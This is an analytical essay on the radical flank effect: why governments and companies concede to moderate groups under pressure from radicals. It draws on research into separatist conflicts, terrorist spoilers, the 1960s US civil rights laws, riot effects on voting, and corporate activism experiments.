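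In 1848, King Louis-Philippe of France refused to extend the vote even slightly, although his own premier pleaded with him to do so, and he lost his throne.

Treisman studied only countries that became more democratic, so these figures leave out rulers who made a modest concession to moderates and stayed in power, as well as rulers who crushed a revolt. They therefore do not measure how often preemptive concessions work. They do show that rulers often act on bad estimates. A target may put the harm it would suffer from repression at 7 and discover too late that it was 20. Even when pressure from radicals makes a deal with moderates the target's best choice, the target may choose something else.

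### Reputation for toughness

A target may also refuse a deal that would save it trouble today if it thinks conceding would encourage other challengers. The political scientist Barbara Walter argues that governments facing several ethnic groups, each of which might demand autonomy or independence, fight the first group in the hope of deterring the rest. In the worked example, this is the row in which conceding invites new demands.

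According to Bormann and Savun's *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, the argument applies only when the target expects to face similar demands again. Other challengers must also be able to see what the target does and recognize their own situation in it, and they must be unsure how determined the target is. A government with only one possible challenger gains little from looking tough.

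Walter found that governments were less likely to concede when they expected more demands later, and that ethnic groups were more likely to rebel after others had won concessions. Later studies failed to confirm parts of this. Bormann and Savun suspected that how the first group had won mattered, and examined 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries between 1946 and 2013. When a government granted autonomy to a group that had fought for it, the risk that another group with neither autonomy nor a share of power would start a territorial civil war rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the following year. The effect had almost disappeared after ten years. Autonomy granted without fighting did not seem to cause new rebellions, although the estimate is imprecise and the difference between the two kinds of concession is only weakly significant.

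India shows how a government can use that difference. In the 1950s, Jawaharlal Nehru's government made concessions on regional autonomy only to moderates who rejected violence. More language groups then asked for autonomy, but they did not take up arms, which made their demands much easier to handle. In the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists to weaken moderate rivals in her own party, and violent autonomy movements spread across the northeast. A rebel leader from the Bodo people later explained that the government negotiated only with groups that showed their force.

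A positive radical flank effect is a harder case than Nehru's. Bormann and Savun compare groups that fought with groups that did not, whereas here the moderates win partly because somebody else was disruptive. As the historian Kevin Young recounts in *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*, President John F. Kennedy admitted that boycotts and protests had made his administration act faster on civil rights, even as he tried to talk Black leaders out of marching on Washington. Other challengers who learn that disruption moved a government may conclude that disruption works, even if it was moderates who signed the agreement.

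A deal with moderates protects a target's reputation only if observers can believe that the moderates won it by being moderate. This is easier to believe if the moderates were asking for the same thing before the disruption began, because the target can then call the concession overdue. It also helps if the radicals visibly get less than they demanded, and if the concession is too specific for other groups to claim as a precedent.

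## What a moderate partner must be able to do

A government or company that would gain from a deal still needs a suitable moderate partner. It must be able to deal with that partner openly, because officials and managers answer to voters, allies and shareholders, and will avoid a group if those people would punish them for even meeting it. The partner must also ask for something that the government or company has the power to grant and that would hurt it less than holding out.

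Two more requirements follow from what the target wants in return. First, the partner must be able to reduce the pressure that would remain after a deal, either by sending its own supporters home or by giving the target legitimacy, vouching for it to customers, legislators or journalists who might otherwise side with the protesters. Second, if the partner promises calm, enough people on its own side must accept that it speaks for them. How many are enough depends on what the rest can do alone. A mass march fails if most of the marchers stay at home, but a dozen people can block a motorway, so a leader who speaks for nine-tenths of a movement that blocks motorways may still be unable to prevent much of the disruption.

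### Distance from radicals

A group can lose the trust of its own movement by making itself acceptable to a target. If it condemns a blockade or joins an advisory committee, it reassures ministers, but activists may conclude that it will settle for too little. If it defends the blockaders, it keeps the activists' respect but may lose its access to ministers.

Distancing themselves from radicals helped moderates win over politicians in the Texas campaign for an Equal Legal Rights Amendment. According to *Are You One of Those Women?*, such efforts can open a political system that is largely closed to campaigners. So moderates can earn some of their access, and a target that has refused to meet them may later agree to. But the Texas moderates needed politicians to support an amendment, and that support did not depend on anyone promising that protest would stop, so they probably needed little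 authority over the radicals.

Moderates' distance from radicals is more of a problem when rulers fear violence. Macías Medellín expects that only moderates without links to radicals can reassure rulers, who want three assurances: that dissidents will not kill them, that they will keep some position of power, and that nobody will wreck the negotiations. But moderates with no influence over an armed group cannot promise that it will spare anybody. They can answer only for their own conduct and, at best, for supporters who might otherwise drift toward the radicals.

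After the Sri Lankan government shut the main Tamil parties out of political influence in the early 1970s, several Tamil groups founded the Tamil United Front in 1972. According to Belgioioso and colleagues, the Front never became the leading representative of the Tamil population and failed to isolate the militants. By the late 1970s, the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam had taken over that role. By then, a deal with the moderates would have bound few of the people fighting. The civil war ended only in 2009, with a government victory.

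### Hierarchical movements and fringe terrorism

The statistical study by Belgioioso and colleagues comes closest to testing whether a partner's control over its supporters matters. In their account, the government faces the danger that a small terrorist group may grow into an insurgency, and indiscriminate repression can bring the group recruits. A movement with a chain of command is better able to keep its supporters away from such a group, and it has identifiable leaders with whom a government can negotiate.

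The data contain 307 yearly observations of 109 primarily nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006. Belgioioso and colleagues counted a year as bringing substantial gains if the government changed a policy, removed a leader, opened negotiations or gave the campaign everything it wanted. They counted terrorism as systematic if groups with the same political goals carried out at least three attacks in a year, and checked that the attacks came before any concessions. They counted a campaign as hierarchical if it had a clear central leadership with lines of authority.

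Neither feature made much difference alone. Campaigns made substantial gains in 46% of the years with systematic terrorism and 36% of the years without it. The figures were 40% for hierarchical campaigns and 37% for the others. The main result comes from a probit model, which estimates the probability of substantial gains as

*P* = Φ(*a* + 0.087*T* − 0.450*H* + 1.706*TH*)

Here *T* is 1 if there was systematic terrorism and 0 otherwise, and *H* is 1 if the campaign was hierarchical and 0 otherwise. The term *a* stands for everything else in the model, including the campaign's size and how harshly the state repressed it, and Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns the total into a probability. For a campaign with neither feature and a 40% chance of substantial gains, a starting point chosen only for illustration, the estimates imply these chances:

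| | No systematic terrorism | Systematic terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hierarchical** | 40% | 43% |
| **Hierarchical** | 24% | 86% |

Only the coefficient for the combination, 1.706, is statistically significant, so the fall from 40% to 24% may be due to chance. The jump to 86% is large, but it is based on few cases. Terrorism and hierarchy were each present in just under a third of the observations, so if they were unrelated, they would have coincided in only about 30 observations.

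Neither riots nor a broader measure of violent radical flanks showed this pattern. Belgioioso and colleagues take this as a sign that only organized violence threatens to escalate. It may also be that leaders cannot call off a riot that nobody planned, so a hierarchy gives them less to offer.

Their account of Albania shows how a government may help create its own moderate partner. In November 1990, after months of demonstrations, crowds attacked public buildings and lynched police officers. The following month, moderates founded the Democratic Party with the tacit consent of the Communist leadership. One of its leaders denounced "hooligans and provocateurs" and offered peaceful dialogue. President Ramiz Alia met the party, dismissed five members of the politburo and promised multiparty elections. But Communist governments had been falling across Eastern Europe for a year, so Alia might have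 conceded without the violence.

Hierarchy is also an imperfect stand-in for control over supporters, because a movement can have a clear chain of command and still lose members to the fringe. Macías Medellín raises the opposite worry, that a well-organized movement could break its promises after winning concessions and start a civil war. A ruler might therefore have good reason to fear a movement's discipline rather than be reassured by it.

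### Concessions to divided movements

Separatist movements seem to contradict the requirement that a partner speak for enough of its own side. Using new data on self-determination movements, Cunningham (2011), in *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede*, found that divided movements received concessions at a much higher rate than unified ones, and that the more divided a movement was, the more likely it was to receive them. However, concessions to unified movements appeared to settle disputes more effectively.

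Cunningham concludes that governments use concessions as part of the bargaining process as well as to end disputes. A government can satisfy one faction, see how the others respond and offer more later. To do this, it needs a faction willing to accept something, even if that faction doesn't speak for the rest. So radicals may help moderates win a concession even when nobody can commit the whole movement to a deal. A representative partner is needed mainly for deals that are supposed to end the pressure.

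Partial concessions are also the usual outcome in these disputes. *Choosing Tactics* (Cunningham 2023) notes that Italy made repeated concessions to the German-speaking population of South Tyrol between 1969 and 2001, each of which increased local power or raised the status of the German language. The southern Sudanese won limited concessions in 1972, but the government later rescinded them.

Belgioioso and colleagues' finding that hierarchy helped is compatible with Cunningham's finding that division did. A peaceful campaign with terrorists at its fringe already belongs to a divided movement. The government can choose whom to deal with because the movement is divided, and the moderates are worth choosing if they are well organized themselves. Concessions may also cause division, since an offer that some activists accept and others reject can split a united movement.

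A divided movement is a problem for the government too. *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (Cunningham 2013) found that more divided self-determination movements were much more likely to end up in civil war. Cunningham argues that division makes it harder to give believable promises and to know what the other side would accept. *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow* (Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour 2012) found that when a new faction appeared, existing factions turned to violence as they competed for political relevance. A group that broke away in protest at a deal could have the same effect.

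### Violence after the moderates settle

Even a partner that keeps all its promises may leave the target facing more disruption than before. Bueno de Mesquita (2005), in *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence*, built a formal model to explain why. In it, a terrorist movement contains moderates and extremists, who differ only in how much they value defeating the government. If the moderates prefer a level of violence *M* and the extremists a higher level *E*, the movement as a whole attempts

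*λE* + (1 − *λ*)*M*

where *λ* is the extremists' share of influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *M* is 20, *E* is 60 and *λ* is 0.4. The movement then attempts 36 units of violence in each period. When the moderates accept an offer and leave, *λ* becomes 1 and the level rises to 60, although nobody's views have changed.

The government makes the offer anyway because the former militants know how the organization works and can help to defeat it. The same arrangement makes the promises believable, since the government can withdraw its concessions if the help stops, and the moderates can withhold their help if the concessions stop. The expected length of the conflict is

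1 / (*σ* + (1 − *σ*)*π*)

periods, where *σ* is the chance in each period that the government defeats the terrorists and *π* is the chance that the terrorists win if they survive. If a deal raises *σ* from 0.2 to 0.4 and *π* from 0.05 to 0.1, the conflict shrinks from about 4.2 periods to 2.2. Total attempted violence falls from 150 units to about 130, even though each period is worse.

The model also implies that a government will not keep its word if every faction settles, because it then no longer needs anyone's help. Moderates who have signed a deal therefore benefit from the extremists' survival and may be slow to defeat them. Radicals who remain active after a deal can protect the moderates' gains, at least when the moderates can help the government fight them.

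Whether a settlement brings calm depends partly on who keeps the movement's money. In 1978 the Spanish government granted the Basque Country partial autonomy. The separatist group ETA had killed 73 people between 1968 and 1977, and it killed 235 between 1978 and 1980. In Northern Ireland, a few months after the Good Friday agreement, a splinter group called the Real IRA killed more people at Omagh in August 1998 than had died in any other attack of the previous thirty years. But as Bueno de Mesquita explains, the splinter groups never gained control of the Provisional IRA's fundraising network or its businesses, so they lacked the means to raise the overall death toll.

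Research on Israel gives reason not to assume that violence normally rises after conciliation. *Moving Beyond Deterrence* used data on Israeli actions toward Palestinians from 1987 to 2004 and found that conciliatory actions were generally related to decreases in terrorism, depending on the period, while repressive actions were related to increases or made no difference. These findings suggest that the model describes a particular kind of deal, a settlement that removes the moderates from the fight. They do not refute the model, because the data covered a full range of government actions, many of them much smaller than such a settlement.

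### How extremists exploit trust in moderates

Extremists may also attack to wreck a deal. Kydd and Walter's *Sabotaging the Peace* (2002) analyzes this as a problem of trust. A government cannot see whether its moderate partners are trying to stop attacks, so it judges them partly by whether attacks happen. Extremists are most likely to succeed when the government's side believes the moderates are strong, because people then see an attack as a sign of the moderates' bad faith.

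Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that its partner is sincere. If the partner is strong, an attack gets through 20% of the time when it tries to prevent one and 80% of the time when it does not. By Bayes' rule, one attack lowers the probability that it is sincere to

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 37%

A weak partner might fail 70% of the time even when it tries. Replacing 0.2 with 0.7 gives 67%, so the same attack barely damages trust. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an attack does more damage to trust in a partner with strong control over its supporters, even though that control makes the partner valuable.

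Israeli reactions to attacks by the Islamist group Hamas fit this reasoning. Attacks in 1993 and 1994 did not stop the talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), when only about a third of Israelis believed the PLO could control terrorism. In January 1996, PLO leader Yasir Arafat won the first Palestinian election by a landslide and looked much stronger. Hamas began a new series of bombings the following month, Israeli support for the peace process fell sharply, and the Labor government lost the election in May. The 1996 bombings were also more intense than the earlier attacks, which could explain much of the difference.

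Bueno de Mesquita found that from September 1993 to September 2000, Palestinian attacks killed an average of 4.6 people a month around major agreements and elections and 4.5 in other months. This is evidence against the idea that extremists attacked mainly to sabotage particular events, although attacks in other months can also damage trust.

Belgioioso and colleagues find that well-organized moderates gain more, which does not contradict Kydd and Walter. Their study left out terrorism that followed a campaign's complete success, so the result mostly concerns winning concessions and is little evidence of whether a settlement survives.

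Vague expectations make sabotage easier. Ben-Dror and Flamer's *Missing the Spoiler* reports that Israeli negotiators assumed the PLO would "deal with Hamas" because it had a clear interest in doing so, and never discussed this in detail during the talks that led to the first Oslo agreement. A partner can protect itself by promising specific efforts that the target can observe, such as expelling members who break the agreement, instead of promising that all attacks or protests will end.

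### A checklist for possible partners

Most of this evidence concerns armed conflict, where a failed deal can cost a ruler his life. Company managers and democratic ministers have less to fear, and may accept a partner who can deliver less. The following questions still apply, and somebody could answer them before any concession is made:

- Could the target meet this group openly without losing more support than it gains?
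- Is the group's demand specific, within the target's powers and cheaper for the target than holding out?
- Which sources of pressure would ease if the group agreed, and how would the group make them ease?
- Who accepts that the group speaks for them, and what could everybody else still do?
- If disruption continued, could the target tell whether the group had failed or had never tried?

A partner that offers expertise or certification, such as a scientific body or an independent auditor, may have no followers and so be unable to call off a protest. For such a partner, the fourth question should instead be whether customers, regulators and journalists trust its judgment, and whether activists would denounce its approval as worthless. It can ease pressure from these audiences, but it can do little about a blockade unless the blockaders respect its verdict.

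The target's power to replace its partner also works differently here. *The Terrorist Endgame* (Bueno de Mesquita 2005) models a government that sees whether counterterrorism succeeds and can replace the former militants helping it. Because the government wants the attacks to stop, the threat of replacement gives them a reason to work harder. A company that wants a certificate may prefer the auditor who asks for least, so the same threat can make auditors more lenient. Auditors can resist this if their income and access do not depend on the company they judge, or if the audiences they need to convince can see which auditors approve everything.

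## The US civil rights movement: federal concessions in the 1960s

Haines built his theory on the American civil rights movement, which won three major federal laws: one against segregation and job discrimination in 1964, one on voting rights in 1965 and one on fair housing in 1968. If the three conditions explain these laws, each should have passed when radicals had made refusal damaging to officials, those officials had the power to act, and they had moderates to negotiate with.

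Which groups were radical depends on the year and on whether one looks at tactics or demands. In early 1963 the main moderate organizations were the NAACP, which worked mostly through courts and lobbying, and the National Urban League, which promoted education, job training and housing. Martin Luther King Jr. and his Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC) looked militant by comparison. So did the Congress of Racial Equality (CORE) and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), whose members defied segregation and went to jail for it. Yet all three groups made largely the same demands as the NAACP.

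The Nation of Islam, a Black religious movement, made the much more radical demand of complete separation from whites but stayed out of the protests. *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (Dobson, 2014) argues that its spokesman Malcolm X almost certainly helped the civil rights leaders by making them look reasonable to white Americans. Greater sympathy among white Americans would not by itself explain why officials acted.

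### Birmingham and Kennedy's bill

John F. Kennedy promised strong action on civil rights in his 1960 campaign. Once in office, he preferred to enforce court orders, and the bill he proposed in February 1963 was modest. He had reason to doubt that he could get a stronger one passed, because southern Democrats chaired important Senate committees and could filibuster any bill that reached the floor, talking until its supporters gave up.

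In April 1963 King began a campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, where he expected the police commissioner, Bull Connor, to react violently in front of the cameras. Early in May, Connor's men turned dogs and fire hoses on marching schoolchildren. Dobson recounts that Kennedy said privately that the pictures made him "sick." On May 10, white business leaders agreed to desegregate lunch counters and fitting rooms and to hire more Black workers, in a deal that a Justice Department official helped broker.

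The next night, bombs exploded at the home of King's brother and at the motel King had been using as a headquarters. Crowds fought the police and set shops on fire, and Kennedy moved troops to bases near the city. In a White House meeting on May 12, which Kennedy taped, his brother Robert, the attorney general, warned that Black people around the country might now follow the ideas of the "Black Muslims," meaning the Nation of Islam. He argued that the government could prevent some of this if Black people saw it as their friend. The president said that if the Birmingham agreement collapsed, he would have to respond with legislation.

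This is the most direct evidence from the 1960s that officials saw a concession as a way to keep people from turning to radicals. But the brothers were mainly discussing whether to intervene in one city, and the people who rioted in Birmingham were not followers of the Nation of Islam. Kennedy also proposed the legislation even though the agreement survived.

On the morning of June 11, Kennedy told his startled aides that he would go on television that evening to announce a sweeping bill that would ban segregation in places such as hotels and restaurants. In the speech he called civil rights a moral issue, but he also argued on practical grounds that events in Birmingham and elsewhere had "so increased the cries for equality" that no legislature could prudently ignore them. A few hours after the speech, a gunman murdered Medgar Evers, an NAACP official in Mississippi. Dobson also cites Kennedy's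 despairing reaction to the murder as a sign of the pressure he was under, but it happened too late to have influenced his decision to propose the bill.

Eleven days later Kennedy received King at the White House together with the leaders of the NAACP and the Urban League. This complicates the idea that a target settles with moderates to escape radicals, because King had caused the crisis and was also one of the people Kennedy dealt with. King was acceptable because his demands were moderate and his followers were nonviolent, even though his tactics were highly disruptive. The NAACP also gained, since it had wanted such a law for decades and now became the movement's main lobbyist in Washington. The events of 1963 are a strong case of a positive effect if King's campaign counts as the radical flank, but there is little evidence beyond Robert Kennedy's warning if only Malcolm X counts.

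### The march and the council of leaders

Kirk, in *Montgomery Bus Boycott, 1955–1956*, traces the March on Washington of August 1963 to 1941, when the labor leader A. Philip Randolph threatened to bring marchers to the capital unless President Franklin Roosevelt acted against discrimination in war industries. Roosevelt banned the discrimination by executive order, and Randolph called off the march. In 1963, however, Kennedy needed Congress to grant what the marchers wanted, and the march went ahead.

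While they were planning it, representatives of the main organizations met in New York at the invitation of Stephen Currier, president of the Taconic Foundation. Currier proposed a Council for United Civil Rights Leadership, which would collect donations and divide them among the organizations so that they would not quarrel over money. This gave wealthy donors a safe way to support the movement and established leaders a reason to cooperate. But SNCC also belonged to the council, so donors were not simply choosing moderates over radicals. Currier had also been in contact with these leaders before the crisis. The Stanford catalogue entry for Currier (1963), *Letter to Martin Luther King, Jr*, dates the letter February 4, two months before the Birmingham campaign, and lists the heads of the NAACP, the Urban League and CORE.

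The Taconic Foundation had already helped to create a large voter registration program in the South. According to Vantage Point History's *Philanthropy and Social Movements*, White House officials hoped the program would shift the movement from direct action to the ballot box, while civil rights leaders hoped it would give Black southerners power. Malcolm X accused Currier of emasculating the movement's revolutionary impulse. Whether the money co-opted the movement or helped it depended on whether Black southerners could register, and officials in much of the Deep South still prevented them from doing so.

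The march was orderly. Its organizers ruled out civil disobedience and persuaded John Lewis, SNCC's chairman, to remove a passage from his speech that dismissed Kennedy's bill as too little and too late. They could therefore show officials that they had some control over their most impatient allies. The council lost most of its money and influence to internal conflict within a few years.

### The laws of 1964 and 1965

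Lyndon Johnson became president after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963. In his first speech to Congress, he made the civil rights bill a priority and presented it as a memorial to Kennedy. According to Dobson, Johnson had concluded that the movement was too strong to oppose, and he worked closely with King and other leaders to plan the bill's passage.

Johnson still could not pass the civil rights bill on his own, because ending a Senate filibuster took 67 votes. There were 67 Democratic senators, but 23 voted to let the filibuster continue. The bill survived because 27 Republicans joined the other 44 Democrats, after the Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, obtained changes that limited federal enforcement against employers. Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act on July 2, 1964. It banned segregation in public accommodations and discrimination in employment. The concession also lost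 him support in the Deep South. In November he won the election in a landslide but lost five states there to Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the act.

The next issue was voting rights, and Johnson already wanted a law. In his State of the Union address on January 4, 1965, he called for an end to the remaining obstacles to voting. Eleven days later he told King by telephone that it would help to find the worst example of voting discrimination in the South and get it onto television and radio. Johnson was asking for public pressure on Congress to pass the law. In terms of the conditions, the movement was increasing his capacity to make concessions more than his willingness to make them.

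SCLC and SNCC were already organizing in Selma, Alabama, where white officials kept almost all Black residents from registering to vote. Malcolm X, who had left the Nation of Islam the year before, spoke there on February 4, while King was in jail. He told King's wife, Coretta, that he had not come to make her husband's job harder. In the version that the Rockefeller Archive Center quotes from Haines's book, he said that if white people realized what the alternative was, "perhaps they'll be more willing to hear Dr. King."

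The remark is an unusually clear statement of the positive radical flank effect, but it is evidence of what Malcolm X intended, not of what officials thought. Johnson had committed himself to a voting law a month before the remark, and assassins killed Malcolm X on February 21. The decisive event came on March 7, when state troopers beat peaceful marchers on a bridge in Selma and television networks showed the film. Eight days later Johnson asked Congress for the bill in a televised speech, and he signed the Voting Rights Act on August 6. It suspended literacy tests in much of the South and sent federal officials to register voters.

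Some accounts of radical flank effects in these years name the wrong radicals. Rooney pairs the NAACP with the Black Panther Party. According to Morgan, Haines also cites the Panthers when he interprets the laws of 1964 and 1965 as responses to actual and threatened violence. But the party began in October 1966, more than a year after the Voting Rights Act, so it could not have influenced either law.

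### Black Power and the movement's income

In June 1966, during a march through Mississippi, SNCC's new chairman, Stokely Carmichael, popularized the slogan "Black Power." SNCC and CORE were turning away from integration and reliance on white allies. King thought the slogan implied Black nationalism and declined to use it. He had seemed militant compared with the NAACP three years earlier, but was now a moderate compared with Carmichael, although he still believed in mass disobedience.

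Haines's funding study shows how donors reacted to such changes. He measured "exogenous income," the money organizations received from outside sources such as individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and governments. Morgan lists the seven organizations in the study from most moderate to most radical: the Urban League, the NAACP, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the Southern Regional Council, SCLC, CORE and SNCC. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957 onward, the movement's total income rose dramatically in the 1960s, and the income of CORE and SNCC generally fell after 1965. Haines concluded that the radicals had helped increase the moderates' income.

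He had to estimate 46% of the figures or leave them blank. But his records were better for moderates such as the NAACP, and his conclusion depends on their income.

Press reports from 1966 give figures for the turning point. *King Gets Shunting*, a hostile column by Hills in a Mississippi newspaper, reprinted a New York Times investigation. JTA's *Militant Negro Groups Lose Jewish Support, Charged with Anti-Semitism* covered the same findings and added the NAACP's findings.

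| Organization | Previous fiscal year | 1966 |
|---|---|---|
| NAACP | Not given | Contributions reached "a new peak" |
| SCLC | $1.5 million | Under $1 million |
| CORE | $810,000 | Little more than half of that, according to former officers |
| SNCC | About $650,000 | Contributions 40% to 45% below normal for the season |

CORE's associate director denied that the fall was so severe but admitted to a deficit of at least $200,000. Donors and officers gave the Times three reasons for the losses: statements by CORE and SNCC that seemed racist or antisemitic, their attacks on the Vietnam War, and northerners' declining enthusiasm now that protest had reached their own cities. Only the first is clearly a reaction to Black Power. The third suggests that some donors stopped supporting protest altogether.

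SCLC lost donations over the slogan "Black Power," even though King had rejected it. Its treasurer, Ralph Abernathy, complained that many whites did not distinguish among the organizations. King was more moderate than Carmichael, but many donors still grouped him with the militants. To avoid the same losses, the NAACP wrote to its donors in October 1966, on the letterhead of a special contributions fund, that civil rights groups differed in their objectives as well as their tactics, and it restated its commitment to full participation in American life (NAACP 1966). Black Power therefore seems to have helped moderates whom donors could easily tell apart from it and harmed those whom they could not.

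Large foundations moved in the same direction. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, grants relating to Black Americans rose from 2.5% of the Ford Foundation's domestic spending in 1965 to 40% in 1970. The Urban League received by far the most, just over $4 million a year by 1970. A Ford program officer who visited SCLC, CORE and SNCC in 1965 judged all three incapable of leading the movement and wanted to reduce the influence of "the man in the street." As riots peaked in 1967, uneasy staff tried to strengthen the moderates. But Ford's interest predated Black Power, and McGeorge Bundy, who became its president in 1966, called equality for Black Americans the country's most urgent domestic concern. Ford also gave CORE's Cleveland chapter $475,000 in 1967, hoping to make it more constructive.

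None of this money is evidence that officials were more willing to concede. As contributions to the NAACP peaked, a Senate filibuster killed a civil rights bill that would have banned housing discrimination. In a fundraising letter that October, CORE (1966) lamented the bill's defeat and the division that opponents were creating between Black organizations and white liberals. Haines counted government grants as outside income, so his totals may include some money that was itself a concession, but private gifts to the NAACP clearly were not.

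### The riots, the Kerner report and fair housing

The urban uprisings put far more pressure on the government than any slogan did. Between 1964 and 1971, more than 750 Black-led protests turned violent. After riots in Newark and Detroit in July 1967, Johnson appointed a commission under Illinois governor Otto Kerner to explain the violence and recommend a response. Its members included Roy Wilkins, the head of the NAACP, but nobody from the Black Power movement. Johnson had been close to the moderates for years. Hall's *The Response of the Moderate Wing of the Civil Rights Movement* gives this closeness as one reason they were at first reluctant to oppose the Vietnam War. After King gave a speech against the war in April 1967, he was no longer welcome at the White House.

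The Kerner report, published at the end of February 1968, warned that the country was moving toward two societies, "separate and unequal." It blamed white racism and proposed two million new jobs, six million homes and higher welfare payments. Johnson canceled the ceremony to receive it and said little about it in public. He resented the report because he thought it neglected his own programs. He also could not have paid for its proposals, because Congress was demanding spending cuts in return for the tax increase he needed to finance the Vietnam War.

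The explanation predicts this result. Johnson had a moderate partner and strong reasons to calm the cities, but the demand was very expensive and he did not control the money. The result is also an important negative case, because radical pressure had never been greater. If disruption alone produced concessions, the movement should have won more of them in 1968 than in 1964.

Yet Congress did pass the Fair Housing Act, which cost the Treasury very little. The act banned discrimination in the sale and rental of most homes, as moderates had long demanded. The Senate passed it on March 11, after Dirksen dropped his opposition. On April 4 an assassin killed King in Memphis, and riots broke out in more than a hundred cities. The House approved the Senate's bill on April 10, while troops were still patrolling Washington, and Johnson signed it the next day.

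The Senate voted three weeks before the riots that followed King's death, so they cannot explain its vote, though the riots of the previous summer may have influenced it. Both the later riots and grief for King may have sped up the House, but they came in the same week, so their effects are hard to separate. The concession was also limited. The act gave moderates a law they had wanted for years, but it left federal housing officials to mediate complaints, with little power to punish anyone. It also punished radicals by making it a crime to cross state lines to incite a riot.

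### Other explanations for the laws

The most serious rival explanation is that King's nonviolent disruption succeeded on its own, by exposing the violence of segregation, and that Malcolm X, the more frightening alternative, was largely irrelevant. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by the middle of 1963, after Birmingham. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act within five months of Selma.

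Research on local spending also supports a direct effect of protest. Jacobin's *How Local Civil Rights Protests Produced an Increase in War on Poverty* (2020) describes a study of Johnson's antipoverty programs, which found that counties with an active civil rights movement received almost 50% more money than counties without one, and that counties with more activity received more. However, organized communities may also have been better at applying for grants, and the comparison does not separate the effect of radicals from that of moderates.

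It is hard to tell whether the protests succeeded directly or through a radical flank effect, because King's marchers were radical compared with the NAACP's lawyers but moderate compared with Malcolm X's followers. Each big shift in federal policy came soon after violence against peaceful marchers, and there is little record of officials worrying about Black nationalists outside the meeting of May 1963. Both facts count against a large role for Malcolm X.

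Cold War diplomacy gave officials another reason to act. Dobson notes that Kennedy and his officials faced hostile questions abroad about how a country that denied rights to millions of its citizens could lead the free world. But the Cold War had been going on since the 1940s without producing a strong civil rights law. It probably made each new picture from Alabama more damaging to the government, so it helps explain the effect of disruption but does not replace disruption as a cause.

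Electoral politics explain the content of the laws better than their timing. Black voters in northern cities had helped to elect Kennedy, and his party controlled both houses of Congress, yet he did little for civil rights in 1961 and 1962. The huge Democratic majorities of 1965 made the Voting Rights Act much easier to pass. But Democrats lost 47 House seats in 1966, and the next Congress still passed the ban on housing discrimination that its predecessor had failed to enact.

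### Riots and white voters

Even if riots frightened some officials into conceding, they also lost votes for the movement's allies. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow compared American counties' votes in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. Among counties that were at least 90% white, the Democratic vote share was about 1.6 percentage points higher in those within 100 miles of a nonviolent Black-led protest in the previous two years, and 2.2 to 5.4 points lower in those near a violent protest.

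Riots do not happen at random, and counties near them may have been turning Republican for other reasons. Wasow therefore used rainfall in the week after King's murder, when about 95% of that month's riots took place. Rain keeps people indoors, but rain in April should not otherwise affect how people vote in November. He first predicted each county's exposure to riots from its rainfall, and then estimated

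Democratic share in 1968 = *α* + *β*₁ × predicted exposure + *β*₂ × Democratic share in 1964 + other factors

where *β*₁ is the effect of the riots. In counties that were at least 90% white, it came to a loss of 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rainfall earlier or later in April, when there were few riots, showed no such relationship with the vote, which makes a coincidence less likely. Across his methods, as PoliSciData summarizes them, violent protests in 1968 shifted whites toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points.

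The election was close enough for this to matter. Wasow simulated it 10,000 times without the 137 violent protests of April 1968, and the Democratic candidate, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations. The simulations assume that King had lived, which would have changed much besides the riots. They also assume that all the votes Humphrey lost went to Nixon, although the segregationist George Wallace was also running.

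These estimates limit the positive reading of the 1960s but do not refute it, because Congress can pass a concession in April and voters can still punish the party responsible in November. The estimates also concern riots, so they are evidence against violent tactics more than against radical demands or King's kind of disruption. The political scientist Ryan Enos, whom Blei quotes, warns against applying them to other periods, because the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones and happened when racial tension was near its peak. By contrast, Enos and two colleagues found that local voters became more willing to support spending on schools after the Los Angeles riot of 1992.

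## Companies as targets: pressure from radicals, agreements with moderates

Companies are usually more able to concede than elected governments. A chief executive can often grant a campaign's demand alone or with the agreement of a few directors, whereas Lyndon Johnson needed Congress to pass the Civil Rights Act. An executive who is free to decide is also easy to blame, as were the dam regulators with wide discretion in Grandy and Hiatt's study.

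Activists usually put pressure on a company through other people: customers who might shop elsewhere, investors who might see it as a risk, staff who share the activists' views, and officials who can refuse it permits. The sociologist Brayden King explained in Kellogg Insight that activists' main source of influence is the threat they pose to the company's reputation. A company has fewer ways than a government to repress a movement, since it can call the police to remove trespassers but can't ban a march. However, it may lose customers if it concedes and its rivals don't. In Luders's framework, that loss adds to the concession cost, and it shrinks if the rivals soon have to concede too.

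### How much a company will give moderates

Baron and colleagues designed a game that measures how much a moderate group can get from two companies competing for its endorsement. The companies, Adcom and Tracker, identify internet users for advertisers, and each offers the moderate group, PrivacyPlus, a privacy policy. A confrontational group, Stryker, attacks the losing company until it gives in. The strength of a policy is the advertising revenue it would cost the company.

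Let *x* be that cost, *r* the value of the endorsement and *h* the harm from Stryker's campaign. The company that PrivacyPlus chooses ends up with *r* − *x*, and the other ends up with −*h*. A company therefore gains from a deal with the moderates as long as

*x* < *r* + *h*

In the experiment, *r* was $20 and the lowest value of *h* was $30, so the limit was $50. Without Stryker it would have been $20. Because only one company can win the endorsement, each outbids the other until both offer $50, and the winner is no better off than the loser. A company with no rival bidder could hold out for a cheaper deal, so the moderates gain from competition between companies as well as from the radicals' threat.

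Baron and colleagues recruited players through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave each player one role, and kept 837 usable responses. The players never met, so the researchers combined their choices afterwards in simulated games. At harm levels of $30, $45 and $52, the simplest version of the model predicts that companies will offer $50, $65 and $72. Players acting for the companies offered $8 to $14 less on average, which could mean that they suspected PrivacyPlus of having a favorite.

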